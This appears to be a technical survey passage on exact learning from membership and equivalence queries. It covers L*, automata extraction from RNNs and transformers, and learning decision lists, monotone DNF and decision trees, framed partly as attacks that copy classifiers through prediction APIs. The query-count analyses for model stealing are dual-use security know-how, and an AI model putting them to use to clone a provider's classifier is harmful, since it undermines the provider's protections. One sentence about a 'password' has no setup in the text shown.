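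Equivalence queries alone are enough if time doesn't matter, since the learner can propose all DFAs one by one. In 1990 Angluin proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DFAs from equivalence queries alone when every hypothesis must be a DFA. The proof uses strings made of n blocks, each with two halves of n bits. A target checks one secret position in each block and accepts a string if, in every block, the two halves have the same bit at that position. There are $n^n$ ways to choose the positions, and each target needs at most $3n^2 + 2$ states.

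Every target accepts the strings whose halves match completely in every block. A small DFA has far fewer than $2^n$ states, so it can't record which of the $2^n$ possible first halves of a block it has read. There must therefore be two first halves x and y that differ in more than a quarter of their positions but lead to the same state. The DFA then ends the block in the same state after "x then x" as after "y then x". Repeating this argument in every block shows that a small DFA that accepts all perfectly matching strings also accepts some string whose halves differ in more than a quarter of their positions in every block.

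An adversary can therefore always find an unhelpful counterexample. If the hypothesis rejects a perfectly matching string, the adversary returns that string, which eliminates no targets because they all accept it. Otherwise the adversary returns a badly mismatched string that the hypothesis accepts, and claims that the target rejects it. This eliminates only the targets that accept the string, which are at most a fraction $(3/4)^n$ of all targets. Angluin called such a string an *approximate fingerprint*, because very few targets share the hypothesis's label for it.

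With n = 100, the targets have at most 30,002 states. A learner that proposes DFAs with up to 400,000 states may need about three trillion equivalence queries. Membership queries make the same targets easy to learn. For each query, the learner takes the string of all zeros, which every target accepts, and flips one bit in the first half of a block. The target rejects the new string only if that bit is at the secret position, so the learner can find all 100 positions with 10,000 queries.

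The result also depends on proper learning, because a learner allowed to propose the majority vote of the remaining targets would need at most about 665 equivalence queries. The password is a more serious obstacle to model stealing than the proper learning requirement.

### Bank cards and network protocols

Real devices usually return an output after every input, so researchers learn *Mealy machines*, which are automata with an output on each transition. For a membership query, the researcher resets the device, sends a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. L\* needs only small changes to learn Mealy machines.

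In a study described in Vaandrager's review, Aarts and colleagues learned models of the payment software on Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards. They used LearnLib, a Java library of automata learning algorithms. Each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries, including the tests that replaced equivalence queries, and the models had between four and eight states. The models all differed, except that the Dutch cards had identical applications. The researchers noticed some peculiarities but no security problems.

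Chalupar and co-workers found a security flaw in the e.dentifier2, a handheld card reader for internet banking. They built a Lego robot to press the reader's keys and connected it to LearnLib. Their four-state model of one version revealed the flaw, and a three-state model of a newer version showed that the manufacturer had removed it.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig note that learned models have also helped researchers find security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, and violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. D'Souza also lists TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of learning-based testing methods, adds Bluetooth Low Energy devices and the user interfaces of Android apps.

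The models can be this small partly because the researchers choose what the inputs mean. A network message contains numbers, keys and other data with an enormous range of values. Researchers put a program called a mapper between the learner and the device. The mapper translates a short list of abstract inputs into complete messages and simplifies the replies. The resulting automaton describes only how the device responds to those inputs, so if none of them stands for a malformed certificate, the automaton doesn't show how the device handles one.

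Most of these methods also require a reliable reset, although the survey includes one for systems that the tester can't reset. The reset requirement is easier to meet when querying a classifier through an API, as long as the service treats each call separately.

### Testing for undiscovered states

The tests that replace equivalence queries in this work are often systematic rather than random. In *conformance testing*, the tester runs a planned set of input sequences on a device and compares its outputs with those of a model. No finite set of tests can prove that the two are equivalent, because if the longest test has N inputs, the device could match the model for the first N inputs and then behave differently (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*).

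Tests can guarantee that a model is correct if the number of states in the device is limited. The tester assumes that the device has at most k more states than the model. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently, takes the device to each known state, tries every sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, and then applies suffixes that identify the state reached. If the device passes all these tests and the assumption about k is right, the model is correct.

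With eight known states, ten possible inputs and three identifying suffixes, testing takes about 240 tests if it allows for no extra states, counting only the longest tests. Each extra state allowed for multiplies this number by ten, so allowing for five takes about 24 million tests, or nine months at one test per second.

No method can avoid the exponential growth, because the extra states might form a combination lock. Each extra state records one more correct input, and the device gives a wrong output only after the right sequence of k + 1 inputs. With ten possible inputs, there are $10^{k+1}$ such sequences. If a test suite leaves one out, a faulty device with that combination will pass.

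Vaandrager and Melse argue that assuming a small k is unrealistic, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They instead assume that every state of the device is within k inputs of a state that the known access sequences reach. They prove that two established families of test suites, including the W-method, already give a complete guarantee under this assumption. In the example with eight access sequences and ten inputs, the guarantee for a suite built for k = 2 covered devices with up to ten states. Under the new assumption, it covers devices with up to 888 states, provided the extra states are within two inputs of those the access sequences reach.

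Vaandrager and Melse give counterexamples showing that the guarantee doesn't extend to three other popular methods, H, SPY and SPYH. The guarantee also doesn't help with long passwords, because their final states are many inputs away from anything the attacker knows. Testing with a systematic suite relies on the hidden behaviour being only a few inputs away, while random sampling relies on it being common enough to find by chance.

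### Extraction with access to internal states

A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) also reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers called its state vector, and a classifier uses the final vector to accept or reject the string. The network resembles an automaton that may have infinitely many states. Researchers have used L\* to look for a finite automaton that behaves the same way, mainly to understand what the network has learned.

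In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) made what was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to apply exact learning to a trained RNN. Membership queries are simple to answer, because one can run the network on any string. They approximated equivalence queries by comparing the hypothesis from L\* with a second, rougher automaton, which they built by dividing the space of state vectors into regions and treating each region as a state.

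When the two automata classify a string differently, at least one of them is wrong about the network, so the method runs the network on the string to find out which. If the hypothesis is wrong, the string is a counterexample for L\*. If the rougher automaton is wrong, it has put vectors that behave differently into the same region, and the method splits that region in two. The process starts with one region and adds one at each split, so it doesn't have to fix the level of detail in advance.

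Every counterexample is genuine, so every state of the extracted DFA reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. For some networks the process took a long time and produced automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limited time or size and kept the last hypothesis. They report that these unfinished automata still matched the networks well. The method also found misclassified strings in networks that had scored 100% on their training and test data.

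Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can look back at all earlier symbols at once and have no state vector that they update symbol by symbol. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the internal values just before the final output layer in place of a state vector. It extracts Moore machines, which are automata with a label on every state. Adriaensen and Maene trained the target transformers, which had one layer and were tiny by current standards, on 10,000 binary strings of length 32 to follow the states of a known automaton.

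In three training runs on each of seven languages, the method recovered the exact automaton behind the training data in 19 of 21 runs. Extraction took at most 0.3 seconds, except in two runs that reached the 30-second limit. For most of the languages, the extracted automaton also matched at least 95% of the transformer's predictions at the end of strings of length 100, which are much longer than those used in training.

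The most important exception for copying is Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones. The transformers hadn't learned it properly. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and their accuracy at the end of the long strings was only 46%. Yet the method returned the correct two-state Parity machine in two of the three runs, because it searches short strings first and the transformer followed the rule on those. The extracted machines were good solutions to the task but poor copies of the networks, matching only 50% of the transformers' predictions at the end of the long strings.

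The opposite happened when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that the target accepts. For the language of strings containing only ones, the transformer never saw a zero in training and didn't learn to reject one. Its accuracy at the end of the test strings was 0%, but the extracted machine matched 100% of its predictions. The copy reproduced the network's mistake, which is what an attacker looking for weaknesses would want.

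Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, extracted DFAs indirectly from BERT-type transformers, which read a whole string and classify it. They trained an RNN to imitate the transformer's outputs and internal representations, then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN. They tested this on 16 regular languages, using sets of roughly a thousand strings. For the 11 languages that the transformer had learned, the extracted DFA matched at least 95% of the transformer's labels, and for eight of them it matched all the labels.

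For four of the other five languages, agreement was between 69% and 76%. The extracted automata could also be much larger than the correct ones. The DFA for binary numbers divisible by 3 had around 30 states, although three are enough. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the transformer had memorised patterns instead of learning the rule, though the extra states could also come from the RNN imitating the transformer poorly. On the fifth language, Parity, the DFA matched 99.6% of the transformer's labels, but this score is hard to interpret because the RNN from which the DFA was extracted matched only 49.9%.

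Adriaensen and Maene consider the intermediate RNN unnecessary, because the automaton ends up aligned with the RNN's internal states rather than the transformer's. Zhang and colleagues say their approach treats the transformer as a black box, but it requires the internal representations. A prediction API that returns only labels doesn't supply these, so an outside attacker couldn't run any of the three methods as described.

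### Extraction from answers alone

An attacker can still use L\* with the network's labels and find counterexamples by testing. Weiss and colleagues rejected random sampling because it can take a long time to find a counterexample when the hypothesis is already close to the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes an alternative that uses a specification, a DFA that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. The method looks for a string that the L\* hypothesis accepts and the specification rejects, and runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string, it violates the specification. If the network rejects the string, the string is a counterexample for L\*.

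In the paper's experiments, this found misclassified inputs faster than either statistical sampling or extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards. An attacker who knows a rule the network should obey could search for violations in the same way. But once the hypothesis satisfies that rule, the search produces no more counterexamples, and the attacker has to go back to testing.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure also suggests an attack that needs no internal access to the target. The attacker could train an RNN on the API's labels alone and then extract an automaton from that RNN, whose state vectors the attacker can see in full. The automaton would probably miss any behaviour that the labelled sample missed.

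All of this assumes that a small automaton describes the network well. Transformers don't always learn one, even when the training data come from one. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers to continue strings from three small automata. The transformers reached perfect accuracy on two, but no more than 98.3% on the third. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work by Vafa and co-workers in which transformers didn't reconstruct the much larger automata, representing board games and city maps, that generated their training sequences.

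*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which proposes automata with numerical weights as models of language models, reports that Angluin and co-workers proved that one idealised type of transformer recognises exactly the *star-free* languages. In this type, each attention step looks at a single earlier position. Star-free languages are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without unlimited repetition. Parity and the divisible-by-3 language are not star-free, so no transformer of this type could match the three-state automaton from the start of this section on every string.

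The size of the alphabet is a more immediate problem for copying a language model. L\* needs a row for every one-symbol extension of every state it has found. A language model's alphabet is its vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it might contain 50,000 of them. Before proposing an automaton with only 100 states, L\* would need about five million rows and at least one query for nearly every row.

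Someone with records of a system's behaviour can also build an automaton without queries. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Its method builds a compact automaton within milliseconds, based on which steps directly follow which others in the records. These automata helped predict an agent's next step and whether it would fail. They summarise the recorded paths, but without queries there is no way to find out what the agent would do on any other path.

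## Decision lists and monotone rule sets

Many classifiers apply rules to a fixed set of yes-or-no features instead of reading a string. A lender might use this policy:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has defaulted before, reject.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady income, approve.
4. Otherwise, reject.

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced this type of classifier, called a *decision list*. It is a sequence of pairs $(f_1, v_1), \ldots, (f_r, v_r)$, where each $f_j$ is a condition, each $v_j$ is a label, and the last condition is always true. An input gets the label paired with the first condition it meets. Each condition is a conjunction of *literals*, which are features or their negations. In a *k-decision list*, each condition has at most k literals. The lender's policy is a 1-decision list of length 4, counting the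 default.

Rivest describes such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, which appear near the top. The order matters. If the lender swapped the first two rules, a guarantor would no longer help an applicant who had defaulted.

k-decision lists can represent every decision tree of depth k and every OR of conjunctions with at most k literals each. For an OR, each conjunction becomes a rule with a positive label, and the default label is negative.

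Rivest also gave a greedy method for learning a list from labelled examples. The learner finds a condition whose matching examples all have the same label, makes it the next rule, deletes those examples and repeats. If some k-decision list fits the sample, the learner can always find such a condition. The first rule in that list that any remaining example meets will work, because no remaining example meets an earlier rule. The learned list may be longer than necessary, and finding the shortest list that fits a sample is NP-hard.

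### Learning from counterexamples alone

Rivest left open whether an efficient method could handle examples one at a time. Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* describes such a method and credits it to Littlestone and to Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth. The learner predicts each input's label, then sees the true label, and aims to make few mistakes. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) notes that this setting is equivalent to learning from equivalence queries alone. The learner proposes its current predictor as the hypothesis, and any counterexample is an input it would have mislabeled.

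With n features, there are 4n + 2 candidate rules for a 1-decision list: each of the 2n literals with either label, plus the two unconditional rules. All start at level 1. The hypothesis labels an input using the matching rule on the first level that has one, and a fixed order breaks ties within a level. After a counterexample, the rule that gave the wrong label moves down one level. Because the order is fixed, every hypothesis is a decision list, so the learning is proper.

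The lender's three features give 14 candidate rules. Suppose the fixed order takes guarantor first, then default, then income, and puts "approve" before "reject". One possible run is:

| Hypothesis approves | Counterexample | True label | Rule that moves to level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | no guarantor, default, no income | reject | no guarantor → approve |
| anyone with a guarantor | no guarantor, no default, income | approve | no guarantor → reject |
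| everyone | no guarantor, default, no income | reject | default → approve |
| anyone with a guarantor or no default | no guarantor, no default, no income | reject | no default → approve |
| anyone with a guarantor | no guarantor, no default, income | approve | no default → reject |
| anyone with a guarantor or no default | no guarantor, no default, no income | reject | no income → approve |

The seventh hypothesis is correct. Only three different applicants appear in the table, so a learner that rechecks old counterexamples needs four equivalence queries.

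In this run the fixed order happened to suit the target, and the final hypothesis uses only level 1. With the order default, income, guarantor, the learner would have needed 16 counterexamples. The rule "default → reject" would have failed on an applicant with both a default and a guarantor and moved to level 2. The rule "guarantor → approve" would have stayed at level 1 and so taken priority, as it does in the target.

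The method works because the i-th rule of the target never falls below level i. Suppose this holds for the target's earlier rules, and the i-th rule has reached level i. The hypothesis then applies the i-th rule only to inputs that match no rule on a higher level, and therefore match none of the target's earlier rules. The target also applies its i-th rule to those inputs, so the label is right and the rule stays at level i.

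If the target has length L, its default rule never falls below level L. That rule matches every input, so the hypothesis never uses anything lower, and each candidate rule moves at most L times. The learner therefore receives at most

$$(4n+2)\,L$$

counterexamples, and one more query confirms the answer. The bound is 56 for the loan policy and 1,220 for a list of length 10 over 30 features. For 2-decision lists over 30 features, the number of candidate rules rises from 122 to 3,602, and the bound for length 10 rises to 36,020.

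The bound also grows with n when the target ignores most of the features. For an OR of r features, Blum describes a better method, Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which keeps a weight for each feature and doubles or halves weights after a mistake. It makes at most $2 + 3r(1 + \log_2 n)$ mistakes, or 166 for five relevant features out of a thousand. Blum's 1998 survey includes the open problem of whether decision lists allow a similar improvement.

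### Copying a list through an API

An attacker can label a pool of random inputs through the API and run either method on the pool. The pool size needed depends on the number of possible targets. A 1-decision list never needs to test a feature twice, and we can pad a short list with rules that repeat the default label. This leaves n! orders, four choices of literal and label for each feature, and two defaults, which gives at most $2 \cdot 4^n \cdot n!$ different functions. By the earlier bound for a reused pool, about 12,000 API calls are enough for 30 features, an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%.

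The remaining 1% may contain whole rules, which on uniformly random inputs are the ones near the bottom of the list. Each rule in a 1-decision list tests a new feature, so half the uniform inputs that reach it go no further. *Testable Testing* (2026) uses the fact that cutting the list off after $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$ rules therefore changes its labels on at most a fraction ε/2 of uniform inputs. With ε = 0.01, this means keeping eight rules, and fewer than 0.4% of uniform inputs get past the eighth.

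Real applicants aren't uniformly distributed, so a rule that rarely applies can also be at the top of the list. If the first rule rejects people on a sanctions list and applies to one applicant in 100,000, a pool of 12,000 real applications will probably contain no such person. The copy can lack the rule and still meet its guarantee.

Being certain of such a rule takes many more queries. A decision list can check all n features in turn, reject the input if any is 0, and approve it otherwise. This list is a conjunction of n literals. Decision lists therefore include the functions with a single positive string, so the worst case of $2^n - 1$ membership queries applies to them too. For 30 features, the level-by-level method instead needs at most 3,783 equivalence queries.

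*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that helps explain this gap. The learner goes through every possible input in an order of its choice and predicts each label before seeing it. On a decision list over m features, it makes at most 4km mistakes, where k is the number of blocks of consecutive rules with the same label. For the 30-feature conjunction, that is at most 240 mistakes in over a billion predictions. A counterexample gives the learner an input it gets wrong, but an attacker using an API also has to pay for the queries in between, whose labels it predicts correctly.

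The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of conditions that must hold together. If an attacker knows which ten features a list uses, 1,024 queries cover every combination of their values and give an exact copy. The attacker can also look for relevant features by binary search. Given two inputs with different labels, it changes half of the features on which they differ, keeps the half that still contains a change of label, and repeats until one feature is left. Servedio notes that this makes any function of at most k features exactly learnable with membership and equivalence queries in time polynomial in n and $2^k$.

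Learning can still take exponentially many queries when the answers are more informative. Mansouri and colleagues study an interface that returns the query's label and the input with the opposite label that differs from the query in the fewest features. Two such queries identify any conjunction. But suppose a decision list begins with "if A is 1, approve" and "if B is 0, reject", and then has a hidden conjunction of all the other features. Any input that reaches the conjunction is one change away from the opposite label, because setting A to 1 gets a rejected input approved and setting B to 0 gets an approved one rejected. The interface can always return these neighbours, which the learner could have predicted. With 30 features, the learner needs at least 268,435,455 queries in the worst case.

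Labels that identify the rule help much more. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) study decision lists with numerical features in which every rule returns a different label. For k labels, d features and a known pool of n inputs, they prove that on the order of $k^2(d + \log n)$ label queries are enough to label the whole pool correctly.

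The inputs with a given label then all lie in one box, defined by a range of values for each feature. To check whether a group of inputs has a single label, the learner queries the inputs with the smallest and largest value of each feature, which takes at most 2d queries. If these inputs share a label, every input between them has that label too. To find the label that the top rule returns, the learner tries each label in turn, finds the threshold that separates its inputs from the rest, checks the result and removes those inputs. It tries up to k labels in each of k rounds, which gives the factor $k^2$.

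The check fails if rules share labels, because a rejected input can lie between two approved ones. By this result, a lender's policy would be much easier to copy exactly if the lender attached a different reason code to each rule than if it returned only "approve" or "reject".

### Monotone DNF

For some sets of rules, the order doesn't matter. A fraud detector might flag a payment if the card is foreign and the amount is large, or if the device is new, the purchase is a gift card and it is night. Such a rule set is a *monotone DNF formula*, an OR of ANDs, called *terms*, without negations. Adding features to a payment can change its label from negative to positive but never the reverse.

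In Angluin's method for these formulas, the learner starts with a hypothesis that labels every input negative and adds one term at a time. Each added term is a term of the target, so the hypothesis is never positive where the target is negative. Every counterexample is therefore an input that the target labels positive and the hypothesis labels negative.

The learner then reduces the counterexample to a single term. It changes the input's 1s to 0 one at a time, asking for the label after each change. If the label is still positive, the feature stays at 0. Otherwise, the learner restores it. One pass is enough, because a feature that was necessary when more of the others were present is still necessary when fewer are. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* explains why the remaining features form a term of the target. A monotone function has only one monotone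 DNF formula without redundant terms, and its terms correspond exactly to these minimal positive inputs.

In the fraud example, suppose the counterexample is a large payment at night with a foreign card and a new device. The detector doesn't flag the payment without the foreign card, so the learner keeps that feature. It keeps the large amount for the same reason. The detector still flags the payment without the new device, and then without the night-time feature as well, so the learner drops both. The learner has found the term "foreign and large" with four queries.

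The next counterexample might be a small night-time gift card purchase with a foreign card and a new device. Four more membership queries remove the foreign card and keep the other three features. A third equivalence query then confirms the formula.

For a target with m terms over n features, the method needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. With 20 terms and 30 features, that is at most 21 equivalence queries and 600 membership queries. An attacker who replaces the equivalence queries with random tests, allowing an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, needs at most 13,305 API calls, including 12,705 to search for counterexamples.

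An attacker who already has a positive example for every term can skip that search and recover each term from its example with at most 30 calls. The attacker can't find a term that no example or test has triggered, so the copy may pass a payment that the real detector would flag, which is the worse kind of error for a fraudster using the copy to choose payments. The copy never flags a payment that the real detector would pass.

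Angluin also shows that the counterexamples are essential. The proof uses n pairs of features. Every target has n known terms, each of which flags any input that contains both features of one pair, and one secret term made of one feature from each pair. The secret term changes the label of only one input, the one that contains exactly the features in that term. There are $2^n$ possible secret terms, so the learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries, even if it can also propose hypotheses but is told only whether each one is correct. For 60 features and 31 terms, this is again over a billion.

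Long terms make this example hard. If an attacker knows that no term has more than three features, it can query every input with at most three 1s. With 30 features there are 4,526 such inputs, and their labels reveal every term, including those that no customer ever triggers. For terms of up to four features, the same method takes 31,931 queries. In both cases the attacker gets an exact copy from membership queries alone, as long as the API accepts inputs with so few features present.

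Without membership queries, the difficulty is mostly computational. There are at most $2^{600}$ monotone formulas with 20 terms over 30 features, so by the pool bound about 41,900 random examples contain enough information for a copy with 1% error. The hard part is finding a formula that fits them. Servedio explains that monotone formulas are essentially as hard to learn from random examples as DNF formulas with negations, since one can replace each negated feature with a new feature that always has the opposite value. This argument fails when the learner can choose inputs, because it can set a feature and its supposed opposite to the same value.

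### Rule classes with known learning algorithms

Servedio's 2025 survey gives the following running times for approximate learning under any distribution of inputs, for a fixed error and failure probability. Here n is the number of features, and "polynomial" means polynomial in n and in the size of the target.

| Target | Random examples only | With membership queries added |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions and disjunctions | polynomial | polynomial |
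| k-decision lists | $n^{O(k)}$ | $n^{O(k)}$ |
| Decision trees with s leaves | $n^{O(\log s)}$ | polynomial |
| Monotone DNF with s terms | $2^{\tilde{O}(n^{1/3} \log s)}$ | polynomial |
| DNF with k terms, for constant k | $n^{O(k)}$ | polynomial in n and $2^k$ |

The notation $\tilde{O}$ omits logarithmic factors. The survey also lists polynomial-time algorithms that use membership queries for Horn sentences, in which at most one literal per term is negated, and for DNF formulas that use each feature at most twice.

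Choosing inputs doesn't improve the bound in the table for decision lists, so an attacker with a large log of genuine inputs and their labels may not need to send any queries. It makes a large difference for monotone DNF, because it lets the attacker isolate each term. A provider that accepted only genuine customer records would block that step. The attacker could still collect enough labels, but there is no known polynomial-time method for turning them into a copy.

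## Boolean decision trees from labels alone

A *Boolean decision tree* classifies an input by testing one yes-or-no feature at a time. Each internal node tests a feature and has a branch for each answer, and each leaf holds a label. For example, a lender might first check whether an applicant is self-employed. It then checks self-employed applicants for unpaid tax and all others for a past default. It rejects applicants who have the problem it checks for and approves the rest.

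The *size* of a tree is its number of leaves, and its *depth* is the number of tests on its longest path. The lender's tree has size 4 and depth 2. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves, but a tree with few leaves can be deep. For example, a tree that approves only applicants who meet all 30 of its conditions can check them one after another, so it has 31 leaves and depth 30.

If an attacker sees only labels and wants an exact copy, the number of queries needed depends on the tree's depth. The 31-leaf tree is positive on a single string, so copying it can take over a billion membership queries, the worst case given earlier. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves and still take far fewer. If the attacker also has equivalence queries, the number of queries depends on the number of leaves instead.

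### Searching for large Fourier coefficients

Kushilevitz and Mansour (1993), in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*, gave a method that uses only membership queries. It measures how the labels correlate with *parities*. The parity of a set of features is +1 if an even number of them equal 1, and −1 if an odd number do. With labels also written as +1 and −1, every function on n features is a weighted sum of the $2^n$ parities. The weights are the function's *Fourier coefficients*. The coefficient for a set S is the average, over all inputs, of the label times the parity:

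$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\right], \qquad \chi_S(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i}.$$

In the lender's tree, let $x_1$ stand for self-employment, $x_2$ for a past default and $x_3$ for unpaid tax, and let +1 mean "approve". Write $X_i$ for $(-1)^{x_i}$, which is +1 when the feature is absent. The label is $X_2$ for applicants who aren't self-employed and $X_3$ for those who are, so

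$$f = \frac{1+X_1}{2}X_2 + \frac{1-X_1}{2}X_3 = \tfrac12 X_2 + \tfrac12 X_1X_2 + \tfrac12 X_3 - \tfrac12 X_1X_3.$$

Only four coefficients are nonzero, no matter how many other questions are on the application form. The coefficient of $X_2$ is ½ because the label agrees with $X_2$ on three quarters of all inputs and disagrees on one quarter.

The same expansion works for any tree. A leaf at depth $d$ contributes $2^d$ parities, all over features tested on its path. A tree of depth $d$ therefore has at most $4^d$ nonzero coefficients, each a multiple of $1/2^d$. The attacker must find these coefficients among $2^n$ candidates.

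Kushilevitz and Mansour's learner searches whole groups of parities at once. It splits the parities into those that include feature 1 and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group (over all parities, this sum is 1). It discards any group whose sum is zero, splits the remaining groups by feature 2, and continues until each group contains a single parity.

To estimate a group's sum after r splits, the learner draws one random setting x of the last n − r features and two independent random settings, y and z, of the first r. It asks for the labels of (y, x) and (z, x). If α is the part of the parity that the group has already fixed, the sum of squares is the average of

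$$f(y,x)\,f(z,x)\,\chi_\alpha(y)\,\chi_\alpha(z).$$

For a fixed x, the average of $f(y,x)\chi_\alpha(y)$ over y measures how strongly the labels correlate with the parity $\chi_\alpha$. Multiplying two such terms, with y drawn independently for each, gives the square of that average in expectation. Averaging the squares over x gives the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of f whose indices begin with α.

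In the lender's tree, the first split gives two groups with a sum of ½ each, and the second gives four groups with ¼ each. Every later split gives four groups with ¼ each and four with zero. With 30 features, the search needs at most 115 estimates, because the learner estimates only one half of each group it splits and gets the other by subtraction. The learner then uses more random queries to find the signs of the surviving coefficients.

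The result is exact because the sums for a tree of depth d are multiples of $1/4^d$, so an estimate within half a step of the true value rounds to it. For depth 2, the standard bound on averages (Hoeffding's inequality) gives about 17,000 pairs of queries per estimate at this precision, and about four million queries in total for a failure probability of 5%. The binary search for relevant features in the previous section needs far fewer queries for a tree this small. But a tree of depth 5 can test 31 features, and an attacker who found them all and then tried every combination of their values would need over two billion queries. The number of queries the Fourier method needs grows only as a power of $2^d$.

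### How many queries a given depth requires

The query bound for the randomised Fourier search contains a factor of $2^{6d}$, where $d is the depth of the tree. At depth 5, this factor is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, which equals the number of possible inputs with 30 Boolean features. The method therefore needs fewer queries than exhaustive querying only when there are many features and the tree is shallow.

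*Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, by Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, reduces the number of queries needed. One application is drug discovery, where each query means building a molecule with chosen properties and testing it. The paper's randomised method first reduces the number of features to one that doesn't depend on n. A tree of depth d tests fewer than $2^d$ different features. The learner assigns all n features at random to $8 \cdot 4^d$ groups and queries only inputs in which all features in the same group have the same value. With probability at least 15/16, no two features that the tree tests share a group, so the answers come from the same tree with groups in place of features.

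After learning that tree, the learner has to find the feature that matters in each relevant group. It starts with two inputs that have different labels and differ only in the value of that group, then uses binary search to find the feature responsible. This takes about $\log_2 n$ queries per group. With a million features and depth 5, the first stage deals with 8,192 groups, and the second adds at most about 20 queries for each feature the tree tests.

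The known bounds for exact learning of trees of depth d in polynomial time are as follows, up to constant factors. The notation $\tilde{O}$ also omits factors polynomial in d.

| Method | Membership queries |
|---|---|
| Fourier search, randomised | $2^{6d}\, n\,(d + \log(n/\delta))$ |
| Fourier search, deterministic | $2^{18d+o(d)} \log n$ |
| Merging features first, randomised | $\tilde{O}(2^{2d}) + 2^d \log n$ |
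| Finding relevant features first, deterministic | $2^{5.83d} + 2^{2d+o(d)} \log n$ |
| Lower bound for every method | $2^d \log n$ |

The lower bound comes from a counting argument and holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose the attacker already knows the first d − 1 levels of a complete tree of depth d, which test the same d − 1 features on every path. Each of the $2^{d-1}$ paths then ends with a test of one of the remaining n − d + 1 features. These choices are independent, and each query returns only one bit, so a deterministic attacker needs at least $2^{d-1}\log_2(n-d+1)$ queries. For 1,000 features, this is 160 queries at depth 5 and about 5,100 at depth 10.

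Depth matters less to a thief who only needs the right label on most uniformly random inputs. For this case, Servedio gives a polynomial-time result for trees of any depth, based on a bound on their coefficients. The absolute values of the coefficients from one leaf add up to 1, so those of a tree with s leaves add up to at most s. The learner ignores every coefficient smaller than ε/s in absolute value, which leaves at most $s^2/\varepsilon$ coefficients. The squares of the ignored coefficients add up to at most (ε/s) · s = ε. The learner predicts the sign of the sum of the remaining terms. A wrong sign means a squared error of at least 1, so at most a fraction ε of the predictions can be wrong.

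For the tree with 30 conditions, the only large coefficient this method finds is the constant term. That term is within two billionths of −1, so the copy rejects everyone.

### Learning by size with both kinds of query

Nader Bshouty solved the problem of learning trees by size in *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993). His method extends Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNF, which works because changing a feature from 1 to 0 never turns a negative label positive. Most trees have no direction of change that guarantees this, so Bshouty writes the target as an AND of several functions that each have one, and learns each function as a monotone DNF.

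A chosen input b sets the direction. Feldman and Shoham (2022), in *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory*, call a function *b-monotone* if a positive input stays positive whenever it moves further from b by flipping a feature that agreed with b. Ordinary monotone functions are the case in which b is all zeros. For any target f, let $M_b(f)$ be the smallest b-monotone function that is positive wherever f is. It is positive on an input x exactly when some positive input of f lies between b and x, meaning that it matches them on every feature where they agree.

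If f is an OR of ANDs, we obtain $M_b(f)$ by deleting from each AND the conditions that b meets. The lender approves an applicant in two cases:

- not self-employed and no default
- self-employed and no unpaid tax

One choice of b is a rejected applicant who isn't self-employed, has defaulted and owes no tax. Deleting the conditions this applicant meets leaves "no default, or self-employed". A second choice is a rejected applicant who is self-employed, has never defaulted and owes tax. The same deletion for this applicant leaves "not self-employed, or no unpaid tax". Each function approves some people the lender rejects, but their AND is exactly the lender's policy.

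One rejected input per rejecting leaf is always enough. If x and b reach the same rejecting leaf, they agree on every feature tested along the path to it. Every input between them shares those values and reaches the same leaf, so no positive input lies between b and x, and $M_b(f)$ rejects x.

The learner doesn't need to know these inputs in advance. It starts with the hypothesis that approves everything and handles each counterexample according to its true label:

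1. If the target rejects the counterexample, it becomes a new b, with a new DNF that is negative everywhere.
2. If the target approves the counterexample, at least one of the DNFs must be wrong to reject it. For each such DNF, the learner moves the input towards the corresponding b. It changes one feature at a time to b's value and keeps the change if the label stays positive. When no further change is possible, the remaining differences from b form a new term.

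The hypothesis is always the AND of all the DNFs. If the learner knows a suitable set of b's from the start, it needs only the second step. *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (2020) gives pseudocode for this version, the Λ-algorithm.

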